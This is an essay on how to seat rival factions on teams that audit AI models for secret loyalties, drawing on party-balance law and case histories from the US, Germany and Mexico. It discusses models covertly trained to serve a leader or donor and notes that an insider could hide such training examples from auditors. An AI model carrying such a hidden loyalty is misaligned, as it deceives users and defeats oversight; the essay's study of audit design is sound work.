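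Seating the groups a model affects comes closest to the definition of a rival. This test is most useful when the model's job shows who could be harmed. If a model ranks asylum claims, refugee organisations have an obvious interest in whether someone has tampered with it, even though they win no elections. For a general-purpose assistant, the test faces a version of Goodin's circle, because which factions a loyalty harms depends on whom the model serves, and the audit is meant to find that out. Seating everyone who might lose wouldn't solve this, because that could be anyone. Affected groups also aren't necessarily opponents, since Ames's donors are affected too and would welcome the effect.

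A rule could instead define rivals by a record of disagreement in votes, lawsuits or public statements, or by disagreement inferred from how people rate a model's answers. Of the five tests, this is probably the best at exposing a tame opposition, such as a party that calls itself the government's opponent but has voted for every budget and security law for ten years. It can also identify factions inside a party, and the eight Republicans would easily pass if the question were whether they had opposed McCarthy. But a new party has no record, and where criticism leads to prison, silence is weak evidence of agreement. The disagreement may be irrelevant to the audit, since two parties may fight over abortion for decades while the same AI company funds both. Some parties would also start voting against bills they don't mind in order to qualify for an audit seat.

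The last test is whether a faction suspects a principal that nobody else on the team would look for. Suppose the two largest parties both take money from a mining company, and a small regional party thinks the drafting assistant plays down the company's pollution. Each large party would check the model for loyalty to the other, but neither would think to test it by swapping the mining company's name for a competitor's. Seating the regional party adds a check the others would miss, which none of the other tests guarantees.

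This test is also the easiest to abuse, because anyone can claim a suspicion. A hostile government could name an obscure principal to get its engineers access to the weights. An honest faction would have to reveal its suspicion to the rule-writer to qualify, which is risky if the rule-writer is close to the principal. In many cases a faction doesn't need a seat. The regional party could ask the existing auditors to run the name swap, much as Miller's foreigners could speak without voting. But then it would have to trust auditors from parties the company funds.

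A group's legal status and size are easy to check but are weak evidence of its motives. Better tests of motive require judgment, and whoever writes the rule will probably choose who judges. A sensible rule might allocate most seats by size and reserve one or two for factions that name a neglected principal, which would at least limit how many seats depend on that judgment.

### Six parties and five rules

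Suppose Ames and Brandt live in a fictional country with six parties in parliament. Ames leads party A, with 38% of the seats, and Brandt leads party B, with 27%. Parties C, D, E and F have 16%, 11%, 5% and 3%. A and C govern together with 54%.

Someone proposes a seven-member audit team with seats in proportion to party size, using the D'Hondt method. This method divides each party's share by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each of the seven highest results earns its party a seat. The brackets show the order in which the seats are filled.

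| Party | Share ÷ 1 | Share ÷ 2 | Share ÷ 3 | Share ÷ 4 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (government) | 38 (1st) | 19 (3rd) | 12.7 (6th) | 9.5 | 3 |
| B | 27 (2nd) | 13.5 (5th) | 9 | 6.8 | 2 |
| C (government) | 16 (4th) | 8 | 5.3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 11 (7th) | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The government gets four seats and the opposition three. Four other rules would be about as easy to defend in public, and they give quite different teams:

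| Inclusion rule | Who sits | Government to opposition |
|---|---|---|
| One seat for each of the two largest parties | A, B | 1–1 |
| Seven seats by the D'Hondt method | A (3), B (2), C, D | 4–3 |
| One seat per party above 10% | A, B, C, D | 2–2 |
| One seat per party at 5% or more | A, B, C, D, E | 2–3 |
| One seat per party | A, B, C, D, E, F | 2–4 |

If the team decides by majority, a rule-writer from the governing coalition would choose D'Hondt, the only one of the five rules that gives the government a majority. That choice would also be hard to attack, because many parliaments use the method and a coalition with 54% of the seats in parliament would get 57% of those on the team. Small adjustments would help the government more. With six seats instead of seven, D drops out and the split becomes 4–2. A threshold of 12% instead of 10% also removes D and leaves the government ahead 2–1.

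The choice changes if any single auditor may publish a dissent. The government then gains more from having few opponents on the team than from having a majority, so it would prefer the two-party rule, which seats only one opponent. Brandt might well agree, since her party would be the only opposition on the team. But C would lose its seat, and Ames needs C's support to stay in office. An even split also suits the government if the team needs a majority to demand training data.

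So far the example has treated the opposition as the rivals, which is only roughly right. If the model serves Ames personally, C may also be a rival, because it competes with her for voters and ministries. If someone at the developer trained the model to favour Brandt, the D'Hondt team has five members from other parties, and the government's majority is an advantage. If the principal is the developer's chief executive, who gives generously to both A and B, the team split 1–1 looks balanced but may contain no rival. D, E or F might look for loyalty to the executive, but the two-party rule excludes all three.

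### The cost of a larger team

Seating every party would avoid most of these choices, but each extra member could leak the model's weights, its training data or an unfinished finding. A leak of the weights would be the worst, since nobody can take them back.

If each member independently leaks with probability *q*, each keeps quiet with probability 1 − *q*, and all *n* members keep quiet with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

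1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 0.05, the chance of a leak is 10% for two members, 19% for four and 30% for seven. Like the six parties, this value of *q* is illustrative, and the real figure could be far higher or lower. The formula still shows that the risk grows quickly at first. Using D'Hondt to include small parties would raise the risk much further, because Party E would get its first seat only on a team of 18, where the chance of a leak would be 60%.

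Adding members also helps the search, but only if they want to find something. Suppose Ames is the principal, only the opposition's auditors search seriously, and each has a 20% chance of finding the loyalty (another invented number). The D'Hondt team has three such auditors, which gives it a 49% chance of finding the loyalty and a 30% risk of a leak. Giving one seat to each party at 5% or more also provides three opposition auditors and the same 49% chance, but the team has only five members, so the risk of a leak is 23%. Giving one seat to every party raises the chance of finding the loyalty to 59%, with a 26% risk of a leak. The D'Hondt team does worse than both because it seats three people from Ames's own party, who add to the risk of a leak but contribute little to the search, though they would be useful if Brandt were the principal.

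Members won't all be equally likely to leak, and their leaks may not be independent. Two auditors from the same party may answer to the same party leader, and a foreign intelligence service that recruits one of them may recruit the other. A single unreliable member can add more risk than several reliable ones. If four members each have a 5% chance of leaking and a fifth has a 30% chance, the team's risk of a leak is 43%, assuming leaks are independent, compared with 23% if all five were at 5%. A government could cite this risk honestly to keep out a party with ties to a hostile state, or use it as an excuse to keep out a party it merely dislikes.

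The risk also depends on how much access each auditor has. If all six parties had a seat but only two auditors could see the weights, the chance that a member leaked them would fall from 26% to 10%. The other four could still propose tests and question the results. But someone would have to choose the two, and if both came from the governing parties, the opposition would have to rely on Ames's allies to inspect the weights.

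## Two-party systems: balance laws, court rulings and those they leave out

American lawmakers have balanced public bodies between parties since the nineteenth century, usually with only two parties in mind. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the campaign finance laws, is typical. It has six members, and at most three may belong to the same party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Most important decisions need four votes, so one party's three members can't make them alone.

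This partisan balance rule caps each party's seats, but it doesn't require the other three members to be the president's opponents. They could be independents, Libertarians, or members of the opposing party who agree with the president on everything that matters. The rule also gives the opposing party no right to choose them. By custom, presidents have usually nominated people suggested by the other party's Senate leader, but a president could ignore the custom without breaking the cap. Steven Walther, who served on the commission from 2006 to 2022, was an independent, but everyone treated his seat as Democratic because the Senate Democratic leader, Harry Reid, had put him forward.

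### Whether members from the other party really differ

Dozens of federal agencies have such a cap, according to *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018). Scholars had long doubted that the caps achieve much. Once the Democratic seats are filled, a Democratic president can look for liberal Republicans, and a Republican president can likewise look for conservative Democrats. The agency then has members from both parties who all think like the president.

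To find out whether presidents do this, Feinstein and Hemel collected data on more than 500 appointees to over 20 agencies and estimated each one's ideology from campaign donations. A Republican who gave mostly to liberals would count as fairly liberal. They found that appointees from the other party do differ in ideology from those in the president's party, and that the difference has grown. They think the most likely reason is "partisan sort". Liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats used to be common, but ideology now matches party much more closely, so a president who has to pick from the other party will usually get someone with that party's views.

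This is good evidence that a cap can change who sits on an agency. But donations are a rough measure of ideology, and they reveal little about people who rarely give. The results are consistent with partisan sort but don't prove it, and the custom of letting Senate leaders suggest names may explain part of the pattern. Ideology is also only a rough guide to who has reason to look for a secret loyalty.

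Averages may be the wrong thing to look at. If a six-member body is split evenly between two parties and four votes decide, a president who wants to control it needs only one sympathetic member from the other party.

### Firing the other party's members

A president who can't find a friendly member of the other party can try to dismiss the hostile ones. In March 2025 Donald Trump fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has five seats and allows at most three members per party. The law let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told the two that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

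The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), holding that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies for penalties, all of which the majority considered executive work. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the decision overturned a 91-year-old precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. In that case, the court had sided with a conservative commissioner whom Franklin Roosevelt fired to replace him with someone friendlier to the New Deal.

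The party cap survived. Slaughter's case was about removal, and the majority noted in a footnote that in earlier cases the court had cut out an invalid removal clause and kept the rest of the law. A president therefore still can't put a fourth Republican on the FTC. But the cap sets a maximum for each party and no minimum, so the FTC complied with it when the court ruled, with two Republicans and three empty seats. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, wrote that a president can evade such requirements "simply by firing all Commissioners of the opposite party".

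Members of at least eight independent agencies, including the FTC, went to court over their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

Firing the opposition left the president's party in charge of the FTC, but doing the same at the FEC would halt enforcement. Either outcome may suit a president who is himself under suspicion. FEC members never had formal protection from removal, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion, though in practice presidents had left them alone. Trump dismissed the Democratic commissioner Ellen Weintraub in February 2025. Two Republicans also left around that time, and by May the commission had three members, one short of the four votes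 it needs.

The caps may face a separate challenge because they restrict whom a president may appoint, not whom he may fire. Take Care's *The Constitutionality of the 5-5-5 Supreme Court Plan*, a blog post defending a proposal for a party-balanced Supreme Court, discusses the objection that such a restriction interferes with the president's powers. The majority in *Slaughter* didn't decide this, but it wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work", and a lawyer attacking a cap would surely quote that.

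The majority allowed an exception for bodies that exercise no executive power. Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work, and the U.S. Supreme Court cited its 1976 decision in *Buckley v. Valeo*, which distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". *Buckley* concerned the FEC, where Congress had originally let its own leaders appoint four of the six voting members. The court held that people appointed this way could investigate but couldn't enforce the law. So Congress can probably protect a rival's representatives from the president if they only investigate and report.

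### Seats for the two largest parties

New York's constitution requires equal representation on election boards for the two parties that won the most votes at the last general election, and has each party's representatives nominate its members. This stops the governor's party from picking a compliant opponent, which the FEC's rule does not prevent. But the clause excludes every other party. It also favours party leaders over dissidents, since a faction that has fallen out with the local organisation is unlikely to get a nomination.

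The First Circuit's *Werme v. Merrill* (1996) explains why a court might accept such a rule. In New Hampshire, the two parties with the most votes for governor could each appoint two election inspectors per polling place, and more at large ones. The inspectors helped run the polls and sometimes count the votes, and one from each party served as a ballot clerk. The Libertarian Party had won over 3% of the vote in 1990, enough for official recognition and a place on the ballot but not for inspectors. Paula Werme, a Libertarian, asked the town of Mount Vernon to appoint her as a ballot clerk in 1994 and sued when it refused.

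The Libertarians argued that they couldn't trust Democrats and Republicans to look after Libertarian votes. They cited a town that had failed to forward its count of Libertarian votes, officials who stopped a Democrat from registering as a Libertarian, and voters who found that someone had changed their party affiliation without permission. But nobody had complained to the state about these incidents, and the plaintiffs conceded that the incidents weren't part of a plan.

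The judges thought the burden on the Libertarians was slight. The rule applied equally to every party, and the Libertarians could earn inspectors by finishing in the top two (though this was unlikely for a party with 3% of the vote). The rule didn't stop anyone from voting or running for office. Other safeguards remained, including a public count, recounts, and criminal penalties for officials who tampered with ballots. Every recognised party could also send a "challenger" to stand inside the guardrail and watch and listen as people voted.

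Because the burden was slight, New Hampshire needed only a reasonable ground for the law, known as a rational basis. The state argued that too many officials would get in each other's way, and the court agreed without requiring proof that adding Libertarians would cause confusion. The court also did not believe that Democrats and Republicans would "put aside their historic enmity" to suppress a third party.

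The argument about crowding justifies a limit on the number of inspectors, but New Hampshire could have kept the same number and given one place to a smaller party. The court answered that a state may choose among reasonable methods, and that these two parties had earned the voters' trust. That is a sensible view of when judges should interfere, but it doesn't make the two-party rule the best one.

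Other courts have disagreed about how strong a justification the state needs. In 1985, a federal court in Iowa considered a rule that let only the two major parties nominate mobile deputy registrars, who sign up voters. That court also called the burden "relatively minor", according to the First Circuit, but it applied strict scrutiny and struck the rule down. Under strict scrutiny, a law must be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. In 1972, a federal court in New York upheld a requirement that volunteer deputy registrars be Democrats or Republicans. It thought the rule would pass even strict scrutiny, because fraud was more likely if one party, or an independent, registered voters alone.

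That reasoning, like the case for rival auditors, relies on the two parties' suspicion of each other. It works best when one party's gain is the other's loss, as is usually true of a miscounted vote for governor. It works less well for a model that secretly favours a donor to both parties, because that doesn't benefit one party at the other's expense.

### Delaware's judges

Delaware went further than most states and applied party balance to its courts. Its constitution let no party hold more than a bare majority of the seats on any of five courts, and on three of them it required the remaining judges to come from the other major party. The bare-majority rule resembles the FEC's cap. The major-party rule prevented a governor from filling the other side's seats with friendly independents, but only by barring all independents and members of small parties.

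James Adams, a lawyer who had left the Democratic Party and become an independent, challenged both rules. A federal appeals court agreed with him. It reasoned that governments may consider party loyalty when they fill policymaking jobs, but judges aren't policymakers, so the state couldn't require them to belong to a party.

In *Carney v. Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court threw out that ruling without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. It held unanimously that Adams lacked standing, because he hadn't shown that he was "able and ready" to apply for a judgeship. He had passed up earlier vacancies that were open to him as a Democrat, and he changed his registration shortly before he sued. The justices saw his interest as a general grievance about the law.

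Adams sued again, and Delaware eventually agreed to a judgment that stopped it from enforcing the major-party rule but left the bare-majority rule in place. A judgment by consent doesn't bind courts elsewhere, so nobody knows whether a similar rule would survive in another state. The appeals court's reasoning no longer has legal force, but it would still be a problem for party-balanced audits, because an auditor who decides whether a model has a secret loyalty does work closer to a judge's than a minister's.

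### Fifteen percent in the polls

Private bodies write inclusion rules too. In 1987 the chairmen of the Democratic and Republican parties set up the Commission on Presidential Debates, a non-profit. From 2000 it admitted only candidates who averaged at least 15% in five national polls and were on the ballot in enough states to win. No candidate from outside the two parties ever met the threshold.

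The commission's defence was that viewers want to compare people who might become president, and that a stage with a dozen candidates serves nobody. Opponents replied that the debates are how an unfamiliar candidate gets to 15%. Ross Perot, an independent, was polling below 10% shortly before the 1992 debates, so the later rule would have excluded him. He took part and won 19% of the vote. He had other advantages, including a fortune to spend on advertising, so the debates don't explain all of that rise.

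The Libertarian and Green parties complained to the FEC that the Commission on Presidential Debates' 15% polling threshold was unfair. The FEC, nearly all of whose members have been Democrats or Republicans, dismissed the complaint, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2020. In 2024, Joe Biden and Donald Trump bypassed the debate commission and agreed to debate on television networks instead. CNN, which hosted the first debate, also required 15% in the polls, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an independent, fell short.

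These rules leave out many people. In Gallup's figures for 2025, a record 45% of American adults called themselves independents, compared with 27% each for Democrats and Republicans. The 45% somewhat overstates the problem, because most independents lean towards one of the two parties, leaving about 10% of adults who lean towards neither.

Giving independents a seat of their own is hard because they have no leader or convention to nominate anybody, and whoever fills the seat for them gains an extra appointment. Reid's choice of Walther shows how this can happen. Libertarians are far fewer, but they have a party that could choose an auditor and replace one who did badly.

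### Choosing the other party's representatives

The investigation of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 led to a clear recent example of a fight over who may represent the opposing party. That May, the House passed a bill for an independent commission of ten members, five chosen by each party's leaders. Senate Republicans blocked it. The Democratic-majority House then created its own committee. The resolution let the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, appoint all 13 members, five of them "after consultation with" Kevin McCarthy, then the House Republican leader.

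McCarthy proposed five Republicans. Pelosi accepted three and rejected Jim Banks and Jim Jordan, both strong supporters of Trump, citing concern for the integrity of the investigation. McCarthy then withdrew all five. Pelosi had already appointed one Republican, Liz Cheney, and now added another, Adam Kinzinger. Both had voted to impeach Trump over the attack. The committee therefore had seven Democrats and two Republicans, neither of whom McCarthy had picked.

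Republicans argued that a party isn't represented if its opponents choose its representatives, because the opponents can find someone in any large party who agrees with them. They also said that nobody on the committee would challenge its witnesses or press its leaders about the Capitol's poor security, for which they blamed Pelosi. In 2022, the Republican National Committee censured Cheney and Kinzinger for taking part.

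Democrats answered that the resolution required Pelosi only to consult McCarthy. Republicans had turned down a commission on which they would have chosen half the members. Jordan had spoken to Trump on the day of the attack, so he was a possible witness, and the committee later subpoenaed him. Pelosi had also been willing to seat Troy Nehls, who had voted against certifying Biden's victory, so she wasn't rejecting everyone who had taken Trump's side.

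Both sides had a point, because they wanted different things from the Republican seats. Cheney and Kinzinger had at least as much reason as any Democrat to look for misconduct by Trump, and they knew his party from the inside. They were excellent choices for finding evidence against him, and Jordan would have been a poor one. But Jordan would have looked for mistakes by Democrats, which Cheney had less reason to do. Many Republican voters would never have trusted a finding from two people their party had disowned.

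The dispute also shows a weakness in measuring rivals by ideology. Cheney was a conservative who voted much like her Republican colleagues, so a test based on votes or donations would have put her close to Jordan and far from the Democrats. It would not have shown that she had become one of Trump's most determined opponents.

Pelosi's case for rejecting Jordan as a possible witness was stronger than her case for how she replaced him. A Speaker could reject a nominee for a specific conflict of interest and then let the other party name someone else. But no appointment rule can force a party to take its seats, and McCarthy gave up the option to name someone else, perhaps because he expected to gain more from calling the committee partisan than from having three members on it.

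### The same rules on an AI audit team

Suppose Ames, the suspected principal, is now president of the United States, and Brandt leads the opposing party. Congress creates a team of six to examine the models that government offices use, and the team needs four votes to demand a developer's training data. The table shows what would happen if Congress borrowed each of the rules above.

| Rule borrowed | Who chooses the auditors from outside Ames's party | Who is left out |
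|---|---|---|
| FEC: at most three per party | Ames, with the Senate's consent | Anyone she prefers to avoid |
| Delaware's former rule: the rest from the other major party | Ames, but only from Brandt's party | Independents and small parties |
| New York: equal seats for the two largest parties | Brandt's party | Independents, small parties and Brandt's internal critics |
| Debate commission: 15% in the polls | Each party that qualifies | Probably everyone but the two large parties |
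| January 6 committee: appointment after consultation | The Speaker | Anyone the Speaker rejects |

The FEC's rule would suit Ames best. Her three auditors need only one more vote to control the team, and she could seek it from independents or from members of Brandt's party who want a job from her. Feinstein and Hemel's findings suggest that most members of Brandt's party would not vote with her, but she can interview as many as she likes. If her party controls the Senate, nobody can block her choice. If it doesn't, she could nominate only her own three, which would keep her within the cap but leave the team unable to demand anything.

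New York's rule would be the most useful to Brandt because she could choose three capable engineers to send. They couldn't outvote Ames's auditors, but they would see whatever the team saw. The rule would still shut out small parties, which may be the only ones willing to look for loyalty to a donor shared by both large parties.

Letting small parties send observers to an audit, as they send challengers to New Hampshire polling stations, would be a partial remedy. A challenger can see and hear each voter, and anyone may watch the count, but an observer at an audit would see an engineer typing. The Libertarians in *Werme* lost partly because they couldn't show that officials systematically mistreated their votes. A party shut out of an audit would find it even harder to show that a model mistreats it, since the evidence may be in training data that only the auditors can read.

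After *Slaughter*, the team's duties would matter as much as its membership. If it could fine developers or suspend models, it would exercise executive power, and Ames could probably dismiss Brandt's engineers as soon as they asked for the training data. If it only examined models and reported to Congress, she probably couldn't dismiss them. But Congress would then have to subpoena any developer that refused to cooperate, and Ames's party might control the committee that issues the subpoenas.

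## Multiparty systems: case histories of parties admitted and shut out

In a parliament with five or six parties, a government that has to give the opposition seats on a body can often choose which opposition parties get them. Germany's governing parties have done this more than once with the bodies that oversee the intelligence services, where a seat gives access to state secrets.

### The Greens and the intelligence budget

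The Greens entered the Bundestag, West Germany's federal parliament, in 1983 with 5.6% of the vote. The full Bundestag voted on the intelligence services' total spending, but only a small group saw the detailed plans. Under the budget law for 1984, the Bundestag elected this group's five members from its budget committee by majority vote. The governing Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Free Democrats (FDP) admitted the Social Democrats (SPD), the largest opposition party, but kept the Greens out.

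The Greens sued, and on 14 January 1986 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against them (BVerfGE 70, 324). The majority of the judges accepted that every member of the Bundestag has a right to the information needed to judge the budget, and that a committee should normally mirror the strength of the parties in the full chamber. But they allowed exceptions for compelling reasons of secrecy. They reasoned that a very small group is less likely to leak, and that the Bundestag can elect members whose knowledge and discretion it trusts. In their view, the constitution gives a minority the right to put its case but doesn't protect it from being outvoted. The SPD's presence in the group also helped the government's case, because it meant the Bundestag majority had not shut out the opposition as a whole.

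Two judges, Ernst Gottfried Mahrenholz and Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, dissented. Broadly, they thought that members of the Bundestag have equal rights regardless of party. On that view, the majority may keep the group small and bind its members to secrecy, but it may not decide which parties deserve its trust.

The SPD's presence was a weaker safeguard than it looks. The party had led the federal government from 1969 to 1982 with the FDP as its partner, so every party in the group had run the services within the past twenty years. Only the Greens had no past decisions of their own to protect. But there was some reason to worry about leaks, because the Greens at the time replaced most of their members of parliament halfway through the term, so two people could have seen the plans in four years if the party had held one seat.

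The Greens protested with a poster, which the online archive Calisphere lists as *Das vor den Grunen geheim ist, muss ganz schon unheimlich sein* (roughly, "anything secret from the Greens must be pretty sinister"). Two weeks after the ruling they put forward a candidate for the group anyway, according to the Bundestag's *Wahlvorschlag für die Wahl der Mitglieder des Gremiums zur Genehmigung der Wirtschaftspläne* (1986). In 2022, when the party was in its second federal coalition, a Green, Konstantin von Notz, became chair of the panel that oversees the intelligence services.

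The Court has since become stricter about small secret groups. In 2012 it struck down most of a plan to let nine members of the Bundestag make urgent decisions on the euro rescue fund, and accepted secrecy as a justification for only one kind of transaction.

The Federal Constitutional Court has been more deferential to the government about what members may see. A Bundestag committee investigating spying by the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted the lists of search terms that the NSA had supplied to German intelligence. The government refused and let a retired judge read the lists and report on them instead. The court (2016) sided with the government. It agreed that parliament can't do its job without access to some government secrets, but held that the government remains responsible for protecting them. It also ruled that a minority on such a committee can sue over its rights only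 if it represents at least a quarter of the Bundestag's members, the share needed to demand an inquiry. A small party can therefore sit on an inquiry committee without being able to enforce the committee's right to evidence on its own.

### Three empty seats in 2025

The Parliamentary Oversight Panel supervises Germany's three federal intelligence services. Its members meet in secret, question officials and inspect files. A nominee needs votes from a majority of all Bundestag members, or 316 of 630. In June 2025 the parties nominated nine people for nine seats, according to the Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2025). Three came from the CDU/CSU, two from the SPD, two from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), one from the Greens and one from the Left, a socialist party that partly descends from East Germany's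 communists. The Bundestag elected six, Das Parlament reports. The AfD's Martin Hess and Gerold Otten and the Left's Heidi Reichinnek did not get a majority.

The panel therefore began work with five members from the governing parties, the CDU/CSU and SPD, and one from the opposition, von Notz. The AfD and the Left have no member on the panel, though they hold about seven in ten of the opposition's seats in the Bundestag.

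The empty seats also let the governing parties publish the panel's assessments of secret matters on their own. Publication requires the agreement of two thirds of the members present. With all six members present, that takes four votes, so the five from the governing parties don't need von Notz's vote, though he can add a dissent. With nine members present, it would take six votes, and neither side could publish alone.

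The chancellor's own party, the CDU, had most of the say over who joined. The SPD, the Greens, the Left and the Danish minority's party won 270 seats between them in the Bundestag election, too few to elect Reichinnek without votes from the CDU/CSU or the AfD. The CDU has had a resolution since 2018 against cooperating with either the AfD or the Left. It also ran the Chancellery, which controls the foreign intelligence service, and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, ran the interior ministry, which controls the domestic one.

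The Bundestag had previously elected an AfD member, the former prosecutor Roman Reusch, to the panel in 2018, and members of the Left had sat on it in several earlier terms. The AfD nominated Hess and Otten again in May 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Wahl von Mitgliedern des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2026). This suggests that both of the party's seats were still empty almost a year after the first vote.

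The AfD also got no committee chairs in the Bundestag. It won almost 21% of the vote in February 2025 and by custom could have expected six of the 24 chairs, according to Brussels Signal's *AfD gets no committee chairmanships in German parliament* (2025). Committee members voted down all of its candidates that May. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 2024 that a party has no right to a chair if the committee votes and rejects its candidate.

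Even a party that is legally entitled to a seat may not get one. In Bavaria, each party group in the state parliament is entitled to at least one seat on the equivalent seven-member panel, depending on its size, according to Aussiedlerbote's *AfD candidates fail again in election to supervisory body*. The parliament still has to elect each group's candidates, which is normally a formality, but it rejected the AfD's, and a lawsuit by the party failed. If an inclusion rule gives a party a seat but lets its opponents vote on who fills it, they can keep the seat empty indefinitely.

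### Parties accused of opposing democracy

There is a serious argument for keeping the AfD off the panel. The domestic intelligence service watches the party, so an AfD member of the panel might learn how it watches his colleagues, and perhaps who informs on them. In May 2025 the service classified the AfD as a confirmed extremist organisation, then suspended the label while the party challenged it in court. The fear of foreign spies also has some basis. In 2025 a court in Dresden convicted a former aide to the AfD politician Maximilian Krah of spying for China.

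Loyalty audits give another reason to exclude a party that wants to end competitive elections. Such a party might train a model to serve its own leader once it took power. If it had sat on an audit team, it would know what auditors look for and could hide the training examples better.

The objection to letting a majority exclude dangerous parties is that the majority then chooses its own overseers. In Germany the reasoning is also circular, because the best evidence for keeping a party off the panel that oversees the domestic intelligence service is the service's own assessment of that party. A service that didn't want a party looking through its files would have a reason to describe it as dangerous. Nobody has shown that this happened with the AfD. But the service also used to watch members of the Left, and in 2013 the Constitutional Court found its surveillance of one of them, Bodo Ramelow,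 unconstitutional. He became premier of Thuringia the following year.

Excluding a whole party is also a crude way to stop leaks. Günter Guillaume, the best-known spy in West German politics, worked for East Germany while employed in the office of a Social Democratic (SPD) chancellor until his arrest in 1974, but nobody proposed to keep the SPD out of secret committees because of him.

The drafters of Germany's constitution wanted the state to be able to act against enemies of democracy, but they feared that politicians would use that power against ordinary opponents. *Procedural Fairness in a Militant Democracy* explains that they therefore gave the power to ban parties to the Constitutional Court instead of the government or parliament. The Court has banned two parties, one in 1952 and one in 1956. It stopped a case against the far-right NPD in 2003 because the intelligence services had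 informants in the party's leadership. In 2017 it found that the NPD did oppose democracy but was too weak to justify a ban. The constitution now also lets the Court cut off such a party's public funding without banning it, and the Court did this to the NPD's successor in 2024.

An audit rule could copy this arrangement, letting a majority request a party's exclusion but allowing only a court to order it, after hearing the party's response. But such cases take years, and the party would keep its seat in the meantime. If its auditor had access to a model's weights, one leak could make the ruling pointless.

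A court could act faster against an individual than against a party. If investigators found, for example, that Hess had contacts with a foreign intelligence service, the court could bar him within weeks and let the AfD nominate somebody else. The party's auditor could also leave the room when the team discussed suspicions about the AfD's own models, and work on the developer's premises without removing any material. With these precautions, the case for shutting out a whole party by majority vote looks weak, especially for an audit, where the majority may itself be under suspicion. A majority should act alone only when there is specific evidence against a named auditor and no time to wait for a court.

 

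### Seats for churches, unions and other groups

ZDF, one of Germany's national public broadcasters, has long given seats on its supervisory bodies to churches, trade unions and other social groups alongside politicians. Its television council oversees programmes, and its administrative council oversees management. In 2009, conservative politicians on the administrative council blocked a new contract for the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, whom the broadcaster's director wanted to keep. The state governments of Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg later challenged the treaty between the German states that governs ZDF.

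The Federal Constitutional Court (2014) ruled that people who belong to the state or are close to it may hold at most a third of the seats on the television council and on the administrative council. They had held about 44% and 43% respectively, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Some decisions needed a three-fifths majority, so any bloc with more than 40% of the seats could block them. A bloc with a third of the seats can't do that alone.

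The judges counted people as close to the state if they had a part in political decision-making, whether or not they supported the government. An opposition politician therefore counts toward the same one-third limit as a minister. The Court also wanted as much variety as possible among the members close to the state. One judge, Andreas Paulus, would have gone further and removed nearly all politicians from the councils.

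The Court ruled that the executive may not control who fills the other two thirds of the seats. Under the old treaty, the heads of the state governments had appointed many of these members, some from fields as broad as science and art. The Court also required rules that stop, for example, a minister from taking a sports federation's seat.

The Court largely left the states to decide which groups get a seat. State leaders signed a revised treaty in June 2015, which then needed the approval of all 16 state parliaments (Moritz, 2015). The treaty gave each state one seat to fill from a particular field. Lower Saxony's went to Muslims, Hesse's to migrants and Berlin's to "the internet". Politicians still chose which groups were included, although they held fewer seats themselves than before.

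Groups without seats saw the new treaty as a chance to gain them. One humanist association demanded that the treaty treat religions and non-religious world views equally, according to *ZDF State Treaty must reflect ideological plurality*. The churches and the Central Council of Jews had seats, but humanists had none. It's hard to say how many seats people without a religion should have, or whether a humanist association speaks for most of them.

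Social groups aren't necessarily independent of parties either. For decades, ZDF's council members met in two informal "circles of friends", one close to the CDU/CSU and one close to the SPD, and many group representatives joined one. If an audit team of nine adopted ZDF's cap, politicians from all parties would share three seats. The team's independence would depend mostly on the other six members, and a legislature that wanted a friendly team could choose groups whose leaders were already close to the parties it favored.

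### Mexico's electoral institute

Mexico's Federal Electoral Institute (IFE) organised the elections that ended seven decades of rule by one party, the PRI, which lost its majority in the lower house of Congress in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. From 1996, the IFE's governing council had nine voting members, officially non-partisan experts elected by a two-thirds vote of the lower house. The three largest parties (the PRI, the conservative PAN and the left-wing PRD) agreed on the first nine. Each party also had a representative on the council who could speak but not vote.

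In 2003 Congress renewed the council without the PRD's agreement. The PRI and PAN held about three quarters of the lower house, enough to reach two thirds by themselves. A two-thirds rule protects a party only if it can gather more than a third of the votes against a proposal, and the PRD had only about a fifth of the seats.

Three years later, the PRD's candidate, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, lost the presidential election to the PAN's Felipe Calderón by less than 0.6 percentage points. He rejected the result and demanded a full recount. The electoral court ordered a recount at about 9% of polling stations and then confirmed Calderón's victory, while López Obrador's supporters camped in the centre of Mexico City.

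In *Partisanship in non-partisan electoral agencies and democratic compliance*, Estévez, Magar and Rosas (2008) studied the votes that IFE council members cast from 1996 to 2006. They found that members acted from the start as "party watchdogs", who defended the interests of the party that had sponsored them. This contradicts the explanation many people gave, that the IFE did well early on because its experts were impartial and ran into trouble later because they became more partisan. In a 2012 presentation, *Preferencias en regulación electoral*, Estévez and colleagues argue that the council as a whole was impartial as long as its members' biases balanced each other. The parties trusted the council because each had a member on it. *IFE*, also by Estévez, Magar and Rosas, describes other ways the parties could stop or counter decisions they disliked.

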